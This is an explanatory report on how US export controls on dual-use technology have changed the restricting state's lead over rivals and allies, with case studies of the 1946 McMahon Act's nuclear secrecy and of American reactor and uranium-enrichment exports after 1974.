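# How export controls on dual-use technology have affected the relative capability of the states that impose them

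## What export controls do and how their effect on relative capability is measured

An export control is a rule that forbids sending a good, software or technical knowledge abroad without government permission. Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, such as a computer that can forecast the weather or model a warhead. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) also includes items with terrorist or law-enforcement applications. Since the Second World War, the United States has at various times restricted exports of nuclear knowledge and reactors, computers, encryption software, satellites and the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI), sometimes with its allies and sometimes while other suppliers kept selling.

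Britain banned the export of textile machinery in the eighteenth century, and several prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, tried to get round the ban to build up manufacturing in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021).

When a state that leads in a technology stops selling it to a rival but other suppliers do not, the rival (the target of the control) loses a supplier and the restricting state's firms lose a customer. Some years later, the restricting state may be further ahead of the rival than it would have been without the control, or less far ahead. The net effect on relative capability, meaning what one state can do compared with another, depends on the technology, who else makes it and how long after the control the effect is measured.

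### How a control works in practice

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It keeps a control list that gives a technical description of each item and the reason for controlling it. Exporters check the item and destination against the rules and apply for a licence if one is required. BIS can also require a licence for an unlisted item if it is concerned about the buyer or the intended use, and it publishes an Entity List of foreign organisations to which listed exports need a licence. If an American laboratory releases controlled technology to a foreign colleague, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country, even if the technology never leaves the United States.

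The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application, and they have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. Disagreements can be appealed as far as the President. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the bureau processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, taking an average of 62 days for each.

Officers may then visit the buyer, before or after shipment, to confirm that the buyer is genuine or that the goods are where they should be. BIS made 1,840 such checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, nearly all of them after shipment. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that BIS selected 174 of some 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check in fiscal 2024, or about one in ten thousand. That total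 includes goods that need no licence, so the ratio understates how closely BIS watches the sensitive ones. The audit also found that BIS never carried out 23 of the 642 post-shipment checks it had approved for China and Hong Kong over five years, and left another 76 open past its own deadlines.

Violators of export controls risk up to 20 years in prison, or a civil fine of up to twice the value of the deal. In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, settled for the maximum civil fine, $252 million, over illegal shipments worth about $126 million (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Weak enforcement affects relative capability because the target can smuggle in some of the restricted goods, while law-abiding exporters still lose every sale they refuse.

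Weapons come under a stricter regime, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers using a munitions list. Nearly every item on the list needs a licence regardless of buyer or use, whereas BIS can vary its treatment of an item by country, user and purpose. A company that makes, exports or brokers a listed item must register with the State Department and pay a yearly fee, even if it exports nothing. The State Department also checks end users through a programme called Blue Lantern. Fewer than a third of the Blue Lantern cases closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

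The two regimes differ most in how they treat foreign products with American parts. As the Congressional Research Service described the rules in 2021, a foreign manufacturer generally needs American permission under the EAR to re-export a product only if controlled US content exceeds 25 per cent. Under the ITAR, a single listed component of any value makes permission necessary, even for a transfer between two NATO members. Foreign firms therefore have much more reason to design ITAR-controlled parts out of their products.

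### Denying a rival and binding one's own exporters

When the restricting states are the only ones able to make a product, an export control leaves the target without it. If another country sells a comparable product, the control binds only the restricting states' own exporters. Whether the target can buy elsewhere does not depend simply on whether the control is multilateral (several suppliers act together) or unilateral (one state acts alone). One state can deny a rival a great deal if it is the only supplier, while twenty suppliers acting together can deny it very little if another is willing to sell.

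What matters is foreign availability: the target's ability to buy a comparable product from a supplier outside the control. Congress has directed the government to consider it since 1969. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, an item must pass four tests:

- the target can actually get it;
- it comes from a non-US source;
- the quantity is sufficient, which for a country such as China means enough to meet its military needs;
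- the quality is comparable in function, technological approach, performance and service life.

If the Secretary of Commerce finds that an item passes the foreign-availability test, the national-security licence requirement no longer applies unless the President overrides the finding. The President must then try to end the foreign supply through negotiation. The procedure does not apply to controls imposed on foreign policy grounds. It also counts goods that the target country makes itself as "available". This is reasonable for licensing decisions but unhelpful for judging a control's effects, because the control may have caused the domestic production.

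Controlled goods and their foreign alternatives are seldom identical. The Congressional Research Service cites a 1969 House hearing on this point. Where the American product was somewhat better, officials might refuse a sale for that reason. Companies replied that this advantage won them the business, and that if they waited for foreign firms to catch up, they would be shut out for much longer. Both arguments could be right, the officials' if the difference in quality matters militarily and the companies' if foreign suppliers are about to close the gap. A control that at first denies buyers a capability can later restrain the imposing state's own exporters instead, even if the rule stays the same.

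In the statement of policy in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, Congress calls multilateral controls "most effective" and unilateral controls on widely available items generally "less effective", and it requires continuing evaluation of how controls affect American technological leadership. The historians John Krige and Mario Daniels go further in *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2023, arguing that controls work only if every producer complies. That is too strong when a holdout's product is much worse, but it explains why Washington works so hard to get its allies to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security concedes that allied rules on chip-making equipment still do not match its own.

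### Four effects on the two sides

States impose export controls to delay the target state. Gallagher, Rand and colleagues reviewed the record during and after the Cold War in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2023). They judge that after the Cold War, when the main worry was weapons of mass destruction, denial "slowed but rarely stopped" determined states, but they do not estimate the delay in months or years. They expect domestic development to take longest where facilities are expensive and the work depends on know-how gained only through practice, and they expect denial to fail for technology that is almost entirely software.

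In the states that impose them, export controls reduce exporters' sales and with them the money available for research. Krige and Daniels trace official concern about this to the 1980s, when the rise of Japan's chip industry persuaded advocates of "economic security" that defence contractors should sell into world markets and put the profits back into research. The loss is smaller for a firm that cannot keep up with demand than for one with idle factories, because the first can sell the refused units to other buyers. Firms also don't take every lost dollar out of their research budgets, and governments can replace some of the money with subsidies. A figure for lost sales is therefore an upper bound on the loss of research funding, and it is rarely clear how much smaller the actual loss is.

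Suppliers in third countries may take over the restricted sales. This shortens the target's delay and finances a competitor, so a restricting state can keep its lead over the target while losing ground to an ally. Allies, however, have suspected that the controls are meant to hold them back. In 1984 an internal memo at ICL, a British computer manufacturer, complained of "technological imperialism" and suggested that Washington was invoking national security to protect American firms' lead over their Western competitors, as Krige and Daniels recount in Issues in Science and Technology.

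Finally, the target may build its own industry. Under a control, customers who would have bought the foreign product have to buy the local one, and their money and complaints help domestic makers improve it. Gallagher and colleagues count this spur to domestic development among the consequences of denial. But many targets would have wanted their own industry anyway, and capacity they would have built without the control is not an effect of it.

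### Adding the effects up as lead time

Lead time is the number of months or years by which one state reaches a given technical level before another. A control can move the date at which each side gets there. Let *D* be the delay to the target, meaning the date at which it reaches the level under the control minus the date at which it would have done so without one. Let *S* be the same difference for the restricting state, its slowdown. Then:

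**change in lead time = *D* − *S***

*D* is a net figure. Lost imports raise it, while purchases from other suppliers and additional production in the target state lower it. It is negative if the industry that developed in response to the control gets the target to the level sooner than continued imports would have. *S* can in principle be negative too, if the goods refused for export relieve a shortage in the imposing state.

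The numbers below are invented, and round, to show the arithmetic. Without any control the target would trail by 24 months at both dates.

| Invented example, in months | Two years after the control | Eight years after |
|---|---|---|
| Time the target loses for want of imports | 15 | 12 |
| Time regained by buying from other suppliers | −3 | −6 |
| Time regained through extra home production | 0 | −12 |
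| **Delay to the target (*D*)** | **12** | **−6** |
| **Slowdown of the restricting state (*S*)** | **2** | **6** |
| **Change in lead time (*D* − *S*)** | **+10** | **−12** |
| Lead under the control | 34 | 12 |

After two years the control has lengthened the lead by ten months, but after eight it has cut the lead in half. Real cases may differ. If the target's attempt to produce more at home failed, the delay at eight years would be six months, the slowdown would cancel it, and the control would have made no difference by then. A government might also knowingly accept the later loss if it expects the early years to be when the lead matters, because it fears a war or is about to field a weapon.

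### Three yardsticks that can disagree

Measures of relative capability include lead time, output or market share, and what each side's armed forces and intelligence services can do with the technology. Krige and Daniels write that by the 1970s the main goal of the American system was a gap of at least one generation in militarily significant technology, which is a lead-time standard. A government could meet that standard while its firms lost world market share, because the refused customers bought an older model from another supplier. Lifting the control could win back that share but give the rival's army a better computer. A control may also hold back a rival's civilian industry for years but barely affect its military, if the military needs only a few hundred units and can smuggle them in. Commercial and intelligence goals can conflict even more sharply, since exports of strong encryption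 earn money for a country's software firms but make foreign messages harder for its spies to read.

Some officials have argued that measures of commercial and military strength eventually converge. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department said in 1999 that a second-class commercial satellite industry means a second-class military one. The military effect would be delayed, because lost sales weaken the forces only once the research they would have funded is missing. His argument also relies on market share, which can change for reasons unrelated to export controls, a problem throughout the satellite dispute.

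The right measure also depends on the aim of the controls. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) pointed out that controls suited to slowing improvements in Soviet weapons might be ineffective and needlessly burdensome against the spread of chemical weapons, where the technology is simpler and many more countries have it.

### The missing comparison

*D* and *S* both compare what happened with what would have happened without the control, which nobody can observe. In the invented example, the restricting state is a year ahead of its rival after eight years, under a long-standing control. An observer may well credit the control for that lead, although the lead would have been two years without it. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the lead would have shrunk to six months without the control, then the control saved six months, but critics might cite the fall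 from 24 months to 12 as proof that it failed.

Official accounts tend not to estimate what would have happened without export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells Congress that controls had "a positive impact" on American scientific and technological leadership in fiscal 2025. It cites AI partnership deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as support, but gives no such estimate. The Congressional Research Service calls the Soviet collapse "partially attributable" to the success of Cold War export controls, in passing and without evidence, although the Soviet economy's poor use of the technology it already had is an obvious rival explanation.

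Governments tend to restrict technologies in which they are already ahead, and to tighten the rules when a rival starts to catch up. Because of this selection, leads and controls will appear together even if the controls do nothing. A rival will also often keep advancing after the rules are tightened, even when the tightening slowed its progress.

Researchers have three partial remedies. They can compare the target's progress in a controlled product with its progress in a similar uncontrolled one, but the target can move its engineers from the uncontrolled field to the controlled one. They can look for a break in the trend when the rule changed, but buyers stockpile ahead of a rule they see coming. They can also check whether the target had funded its own programme before the control, but a programme that predates the control on paper may have received serious money only because of it.

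## The US ban on sharing nuclear weapons knowledge, 1946 to 1958

The United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War with British and Canadian help, then stopped sharing most of what it knew with either country. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, often called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, made this policy law. It banned sharing weapon designs with allies as well as rivals. While the ban was in force, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949 and Britain did so in October 1952.

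### How wartime sharing ended

Britain had a bomb project before the United States did. In March 1940 two physicists at the University of Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, and British findings later helped persuade Washington to begin a full-scale programme. In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill pooled the two efforts. The preamble to the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) gives as one reason that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources. Each government promised never to use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent.

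Atomic sharing between the United States and Britain was uneven from the start. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department adviser Arneson, quotes an agreement that promised a full exchange on research but left the design and operation of large plants to case-by-case arrangements. British scientists therefore helped design the bomb at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, but learned much less about the factories that made its explosive material. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park in September 1944 that "full collaboration" would continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides ended it. Congress saw neither agreement, and after Roosevelt died, responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park agreement.

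Cooperation broke down before Congress acted. In November 1945 Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Attlee thought this covered help with the plutonium reactors that Britain planned to build. Truman replied that it covered only basic science. According to Arneson, American officials also worried about putting such reactors in a country so exposed to attack, and about how a new agreement would affect United Nations talks on international control. The negotiators gave up in the spring of 1946.

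### What the Act prohibited

McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, from December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only technical information. Legislators found it hard to separate the two, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, and news of Soviet atomic espionage in North America in early 1946 strengthened the case for tighter secrecy. Truman signed the final version on 1 August 1946.

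The U.S. Congress, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, created a category of "restricted data". It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissionable material such as plutonium, and on using that material to generate power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission cleared for publication. The main prohibitions were these:

- no exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed;
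- no disclosure of restricted data to help a foreign nation or injure the United States, with a possible death sentence if the offender intended injury;
- no export of fissionable material, and no direct or indirect part in producing it abroad;
- no licence for any foreign government to make or use atomic equipment.

The ban was stricter than an ordinary export control, under which officials can license a sale to a trusted buyer. The Commission could not make an exception for an ally. Only a treaty or an agreement that Congress approved after the Act could override the ban, so the Quebec and Hyde Park agreements had no legal force against it.

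McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that Congress would not have passed the Act if it had seen the Quebec Agreement. He may have been right, but Truman's administration was already withholding the plant designs that Britain wanted most, so some of the damage to British work would probably have happened anyway. The Act made that refusal much harder to reverse.

### The Soviet bomb and what the spies contributed

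By August 1946 the Soviet Union already had the bomb's design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, had come to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British delegation. He gave Soviet intelligence a sketch of the bomb with its important dimensions and explained implosion, which uses conventional explosives to compress nuclear material until it detonates. He also attended a 1946 conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that Oscar Seborer, another spy at the Manhattan Project, passed on design information between 1944 and 1946.

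The Soviet test came 49 months after the first American one. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* draws on Soviet archives and interviews with participants. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) summarises his view that without any intelligence, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952. By that estimate, intelligence saved the Soviet Union between one and three years.

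Other estimates are similar or a little lower. Gordon Dean, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, told an interviewer that the spies had saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017). A later estimate in History Today's *Catching Fuchs* is six months to two years for Fuchs alone. Flerov had a motive to protect his colleagues' reputation and Dean did not, so their agreement makes the estimate somewhat more credible. However, neither could observe how the Soviet programme would have progressed without spies.

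Forecasts from before the test are another check, because most of the forecasters did not know what Fuchs had passed on. American intelligence estimated in 1946 that the Soviet Union might have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes another 1946 forecast that it would take about five years, and quotes the physicist Arthur Compton saying in 1948 that he would not be surprised if it took until 1970. The two 1946 forecasts fit Holloway's dates. All three are rough guides, since the forecasters could also have misjudged Soviet industry or uranium supply.

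Espionage did not give the Soviet Union the factories it needed to build a bomb. As Flerov pointed out, Soviet workers still had to make the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people were working on the project. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, wrote that the stolen material let his team bypass "many very labor-intensive phases". But the secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, suspected that the reports were disinformation, and Stalin offered Kurchatov whatever he wanted only after the US bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that the bomb worked, a fact that no secrecy law could have hidden.

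The Act did little, if anything, to delay the first Soviet bomb. The US design had leaked before Congress passed the Act, and the United States would have kept its remaining production secrets from the Soviet Union even without a new law.

### Britain repeats the work

Attlee's government had announced plans for large plutonium reactors before the Act became law. On 8 January 1947 a cabinet committee decided to build a bomb. Its members feared that the United States might return to isolationism and that Britain would cease to be a great power, and they resented the American withdrawal from wartime sharing. Both fears would have remained under a more generous American law, so Britain would probably have wanted its own bomb anyway. If so, the Act hurt Britain mainly by making the work slower and more expensive.

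William Penney, who led the bomb design, had worked at Los Alamos, so his team started with some knowledge of bomb design. Britain knew less about producing plutonium, and its engineers had to design their own reactors and the plant to extract plutonium from the spent fuel. They built two air-cooled reactors at Windscale in north-west England, which began operating in October 1950 and June 1951. Britain tested a plutonium implosion device off Western Australia on 3 October 1952.

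Britain tested its first atomic bomb five years and nine months after the cabinet committee's decision. The United States had needed about three years from June 1942, when the Army took over its project, and the Soviet Union about four from Stalin's offer to Kurchatov. Most of these differences may have come from post-war Britain having far less money and manpower to spare, so they do not show how many months the Act delayed the British bomb. Attlee claimed only that American information would help Britain solve its problems faster. Production stayed slow after the test. Britain had 10 atomic bombs in 1955 and 14 in 1956, while the United States had 56 in 1948.

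Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, Britain and the United States split new uranium ore equally, and stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 the two countries agreed the *Modus Vivendi*, which gave the United States most of the ore. It also replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending Britain's right to be asked before an atomic attack. In return, the United States agreed to exchange information with Britain in nine areas. Arneson wrote that the United States then shared less than the British wanted, and he called the Act "the inhibiting factor". At least in these years, the United States got what it wanted from Britain without giving up much secrecy.

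### Why Washington reversed course

Congress loosened the ban in three steps. The first, *Public Law 235* (1951), let the Atomic Energy Commission share data on reactors and on producing fissionable material, but not on the design of weapons. The commissioners had to agree unanimously, the President had to certify in writing that sharing would promote American security, and a congressional committee had to have 30 days' notice.

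The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 came out of Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme, which promoted civilian nuclear power. The Act kept a general ban on exchanging restricted data but allowed exceptions that the law specifically authorised, in wording that remains in the U.S. Code. Allies could learn enough about American weapons to plan for their use and train with them, but not how to build them.

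The last step came after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957 and Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb the following month. In January 1958 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed sharing with allies that made "substantial and material contributions" to defence, a condition that is still in the U.S. Code. Britain met it easily, having hosted American nuclear bombers since 1948. For help with weapon design, Congress also required that the ally had already made substantial progress on its own weapons, and only Britain qualified. The ban had kept American designs from the British until they could build a bomb without them, and after that it mainly hindered joint planning against the Soviet Union.

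The United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, called it "the Great Prize". Britain gained access to American nuclear materials, technology and information, and between 1962 and 1991 it carried out 24 nuclear tests at the American site in Nevada. The United States received the data from those tests.

### Effects on the lead, on influence and on allied effort

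The dates of the first tests roughly measure the American lead. The hydrogen-bomb column covers two-stage weapons, in which a fission explosion sets off a separate fusion stage.

| Country | First atomic test | Months behind the US | First successful two-stage hydrogen bomb | Months behind the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – | November 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 49 | November 1955 | 36 |
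| Britain | October 1952 | 87 | November 1957 | 60 |

The American lead over the Soviet Union was about a year shorter for the hydrogen bomb than for the atomic bomb, even though Soviet scientists, in Holloway's account, developed thermonuclear weapons independently. They had also tested a smaller, partly thermonuclear device in August 1953. These facts are evidence against the idea that secrecy under the Act preserved a long lead over the main rival. Secrecy may still have helped, because the lead might have shrunk further if American designs had leaked again.

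Supporters of the Act could reasonably argue that shared secrets would have leaked through Britain. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1951), the congressional body that oversaw the programme, reported no known successful atomic espionage against the United States since mid-1946, but further breaches in Britain. Fuchs had returned to Britain to a senior post at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, and worked there until his arrest in early 1950. American production data sent to Harwell in those years could have reached Moscow. The committee was defending a system it supervised, and its record covered only spies it knew about. Seborer's case shows how long a spy could escape public notice. Still, the risk of leaks through Britain is the best reason to think that the Act kept some information from the Soviet Union. This argument applies mainly to the period before Fuchs confessed,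 and the United States found its workable hydrogen-bomb design only in 1951, after his arrest.

Secrecy also works better against countries without spies or wartime experience. In 1940, before any government ordered them to, scientists in the United States withheld a paper showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, German scientists made their own measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Publishing the American paper might have corrected their error. The evidence that the Act itself held other countries back is weaker. After the Soviet Union and Britain, no other country tested a bomb until France in 1960, but few others had the money, the scientists and the political will to try.

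Secrecy also hindered American researchers. The physicist Leo Szilard told the Senate in December 1945 that strict limits on sharing information had kept them from realizing in 1940 that they could produce enough uranium-235 for a bomb. British scientists, who shared information more freely among themselves, worked this out and told Washington in 1941. Szilard believed that the United States might otherwise have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. He was campaigning against tight controls, and his date is speculative. But the episode shows that a country can lose useful knowledge by cutting off an ally working on the same problem, and the Act ended much of the exchange with Britain after 1946.

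The evidence from these two programmes largely supports the charge that the Act hurt Britain, an ally, more than the Soviet Union, a rival. Britain lost access to information it had been promised during the war, while the Soviet Union lost at most what it might have stolen through Britain. The alliance also paid twice for reactors, plutonium plants and weapon design, although Britain would have built some of these anyway to have a force under its own control.

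The ban gave Washington little influence over whether Britain became a nuclear power. It gave Washington more influence in negotiations over uranium, because the British still hoped to get information in return. Britain came to depend on American cooperation for its weapons and American territory for its tests only after the ban ended in 1958.

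## Reactor and uranium enrichment exports since 1974

After giving up the near-total secrecy of the McMahon Act, the United States began selling reactors and fuel to countries that promised to use them peacefully. It signed 22 agreements on civil nuclear cooperation by the end of 1955, and at one time had such agreements with more than 40 countries. Until the early 1970s, American companies supplied most of the reactors sold outside the Soviet bloc, and the US government enriched nearly all of the uranium that fuelled them. The United States then tightened its terms while other suppliers offered easier ones, and it lost its dominance in both markets. The controls may not have caused this decline, because foreign buyers had begun to look elsewhere before the main ones took effect.

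### Why the same plant can supply power stations and bombs

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The most common reactors need 3 or 4 per cent, and bombs typically about 90 per cent. Enrichment plants raise the concentration, and the industry measures the effort in separative work units. By the standard formula, reaching 4 per cent takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, because it removes most of the uranium-238.

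*Evaluation Of Selected Features Of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law And Policy* (1980), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office, cites a White House estimate that a bomb takes about 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Producing that amount at 90 per cent enrichment takes roughly 2,900 separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort. American reactors need about 15 million SWU a year, according to Power Magazine, or some 160,000 for each of the country's 94 reactors. A plant that supplies one reactor could therefore make enough material for about 50 bombs a year if its owner reconfigured it.

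The other bomb material is plutonium, which reprocessing plants separate from spent reactor fuel. About 10 kilograms is enough for a weapon. American controls after 1974 concentrated on enrichment and reprocessing.

### Washington tightens its terms, 1974 to 1978

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor and a reprocessing plant, neither of which was under international inspection. According to GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), the United States had relied mainly on treaty pledges and inspections until then. It now tried to stop other countries from acquiring the means to make weapons material.

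A few weeks after the test, the Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing long-term enrichment contracts because demand exceeded its capacity, not because of the test. GAO found that signed and pending contracts covered reactors totalling 364,900 megawatts, 44,000 more than the Commission's plants could supply. An official gave the same explanation in a later Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript. Foreign customers had made 78 of the 93 pending requests. The Atomic Energy Commission exempted only Egypt, Israel and Iran, and contracting did not reopen for almost four years.

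The closure resulted from a shortage rather than an export control, since no rule forbade the exports and American utilities had to wait too. Foreign customers still learned that their only large supplier could turn them away without warning. West Germans considered the decision capricious. In 1975 President Ford's advisers wanted an early commitment to new capacity so that buyers would see the United States as a reliable supplier, according to a memorandum in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. They also wanted private companies to take over the government's monopoly, which required deciding who would build the next plant and with what guarantees.

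The United States meanwhile sought common rules with other exporters, who formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group published guidelines in February 1978 for supplying and using certain nuclear materials and equipment, but did not agree on common sanctions for violators. Many developing countries objected that the guidelines protected the suppliers' power over their customers.

In April 1977, President Carter went further on his own by indefinitely deferring commercial reprocessing in the United States and slowing work on reactors that would run on plutonium. He urged other countries to do the same, but few did. Sixty-six countries joined a study he had proposed on the risks of nuclear fuel, which concluded in 1980 that reprocessing was no more dangerous than the alternatives.

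Congress put much of the policy into law with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. From March 1980, countries without nuclear weapons had to accept international inspection of all their nuclear activities to receive American nuclear exports. Congress also told the President to renegotiate existing agreements, partly to gain more control over the reprocessing of American-supplied fuel. In return, Congress promised reliable fuel supplies to countries that complied. By 1981, as GAO reported, most of the agreements remained unchanged, and a worldwide surplus of enrichment had made the promise of fuel less attractive.

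### Customers turn to European suppliers

Two European enrichment companies gained from these events. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands owned Urenco, while France led Eurodif and co-owned it with other countries. Both companies began before the order book closed. Many governments were already uneasy about depending on a single supplier in the early 1970s, and the Arab oil embargo of 1973 made them more so. France, West Germany, Sweden and Britain also signed enrichment contracts with the Soviet Union.

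For nearly four years, the closure kept the United States from competing with these suppliers for new long-term contracts. The United States had a monopoly on enrichment outside the Soviet bloc until 1975, but its share of the market fell to 60 per cent by 1983 and 47 per cent a few years later. By 1998 it was about 37 per cent, against 23 per cent for Eurodif and its French parent and 11 per cent for Urenco, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The American figure is the share held by USEC, the company that took over the government's plants, and it overstates American production because USEC was also reselling uranium from dismantled Russian warheads.

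USEC announced in June 2000 that it would stop enriching uranium at one of its plants, in Portsmouth, Ohio, citing global overcapacity (GAO, *U.S. Purchase of Russian Uranium*). Six months later it filed trade complaints accusing two European companies of selling below cost (Nuclear Engineering International, *Is trade action fair on U?*).

American reactor makers lost ground sooner. The table uses GAO's yearly figures for reactor exports outside the communist countries, converted here to annual averages.

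| Period | US exports (megawatts a year) | All exports (megawatts a year) | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1973 | 5,360 | 6,240 | 86% |
| 1974–1977 | 3,860 | 8,600 | 45% |
| 1978–1980 | 1,260 | 3,260 | 39% |

### How much of the loss the controls caused

American firms won every reactor export order in 1972 but only five of nine in 1973, before India's test and the closure of the order book. Their share fell further after the 1978 Act, but the collapse of the market caused most of the drop in their exports. If they had kept their 45 per cent share, they would have exported about 1,460 megawatts a year in 1978–1980 instead of 1,260, so the loss of share explains about 200 megawatts of the 2,600-megawatt annual drop. Even that figure is uncertain, because customers worldwide ordered only 12 reactors in those three years and one contract could move the share by several points.

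GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) found "little evidence" that the Act had caused lost sales. It did find that earlier American policies had played a part in Brazil and Iran. The cases it examined, then and in 1981, differ a good deal:

- **Brazil** agreed in 1975 to buy at least two reactors from West Germany, together with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The closed order book and the American refusal to export enrichment technology both pushed it towards the deal, but Brazil also wanted a nuclear industry of its own.
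- **Iran** ordered six reactors from West Germany and France between 1975 and 1977. American firms could not compete because Iran rejected a US veto over sending spent fuel for reprocessing. After the 1979 revolution, the new government planned to abandon the programme.
- **Spain** chose German reactors because of better financing, and in **South Africa** General Electric lost its winning bid when its consortium with a European firm broke up.
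- **Argentina** gave a German firm a contract for a reactor vessel and other parts, worth an estimated $60 million, after an American company ran into the Act's inspection rules. It bought the reactor itself from West Germany too, but American firms did not make that type.

The Argentine parts contract is the clearest example of a sale that American industry lost because of the Act, and it was small. Westinghouse sold four reactors to South Korea during the same period, though the buyer insisted on a right to cancel if export licences came late.

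The Commerce Department thought this kind of accounting understated the damage. Buyers weigh price, finance, politics and the risk of a late licence together, so an auditor will rarely find one factor that decided a sale, even if each one made the American bid less attractive. The objection is fair, and GAO itself accepted that American companies were at "some disadvantage". They may have lost more business because of the controls than the identifiable contracts, but the objection doesn't show how much more.

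Several other causes would have reduced the American share even without controls. American firms helped create their own competitors by selling technology to France, West Germany, Italy and Japan, which all built their reactor industries partly on it. Demand at home was also weak. By 1981 American utilities had placed no recent reactor orders and had cancelled six, leaving manufacturers little domestic work to keep factories and engineers busy. Later, high costs made American reactors hard to sell. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost more than twice the original estimate.

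Export controls probably mattered more to buyers of enrichment than to buyers of reactors, but here too they were not the main cause of lost American sales. Energy Department officials told GAO that some foreign customers had ended contracts because they feared licence delays or wanted more secure supplies. A 1979 memo held by the NRC lists four contracts lost in West Germany and Spain, but adds that the customers' reactor projects had been cancelled or delayed. GAO's *The U.S. Uranium Enrichment Services Program* (1985) attributes the programme's decline to slower growth in nuclear power, foreign competition, resales of surplus uranium and high American prices.

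Technology partly explains those prices. The American plants used gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers. Urenco spun the gas in centrifuges, which need only about 5 per cent as much electricity. Eurodif also used diffusion but still won customers, so cheaper technology cannot fully explain the two companies' sales. Both could also offer buyers a second source of fuel.

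### Russia and China take over

Europe was the first to benefit from the American decline, but Russia now leads in enrichment. Kirill Komarov of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, said that it held nearly 40 per cent of the market and that a quarter of American nuclear plants relied on Russian uranium (China Daily, 2025). He had an interest in making Rosatom look indispensable, but American policy supports the general picture. The United States has banned imports of Russian uranium, yet it allows waivers while it looks for replacements. A New Mexico plant owned by Urenco, a European company, supplies about 4.3 million units a year, which is less than a third of American demand but much of the enrichment done on American soil.

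China has joined Russia as a leading builder of reactors. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that 94 per cent of the reactors started worldwide in the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design, but this figure includes reactors built at home as well as exports. Counts of new starts in 2025 vary between ten and eleven, but the IEA and the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) agree that nine were in China. China has exported power reactors only to Pakistan, while Russia is building in several countries, including Bangladesh, Egypt and Turkey. Russia is therefore the dominant exporter, and China's strength is mostly in its home market.

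American rules of the 1970s contributed little to Russia's or China's current position. The Soviet Union already had a large enrichment industry before 1974, and Russia now lends its foreign customers much of the price of a reactor. China builds reactors at home at a rate the United States has not matched for decades. Innovation Reform Project's *Restoring America's Nuclear Energy Leadership and Exports* (2024) notes that private American firms now compete against Russian and Chinese state-owned firms. Although American controls did not give Russia its money or factories, they may have helped it win customers who disliked the conditions attached to American exports.

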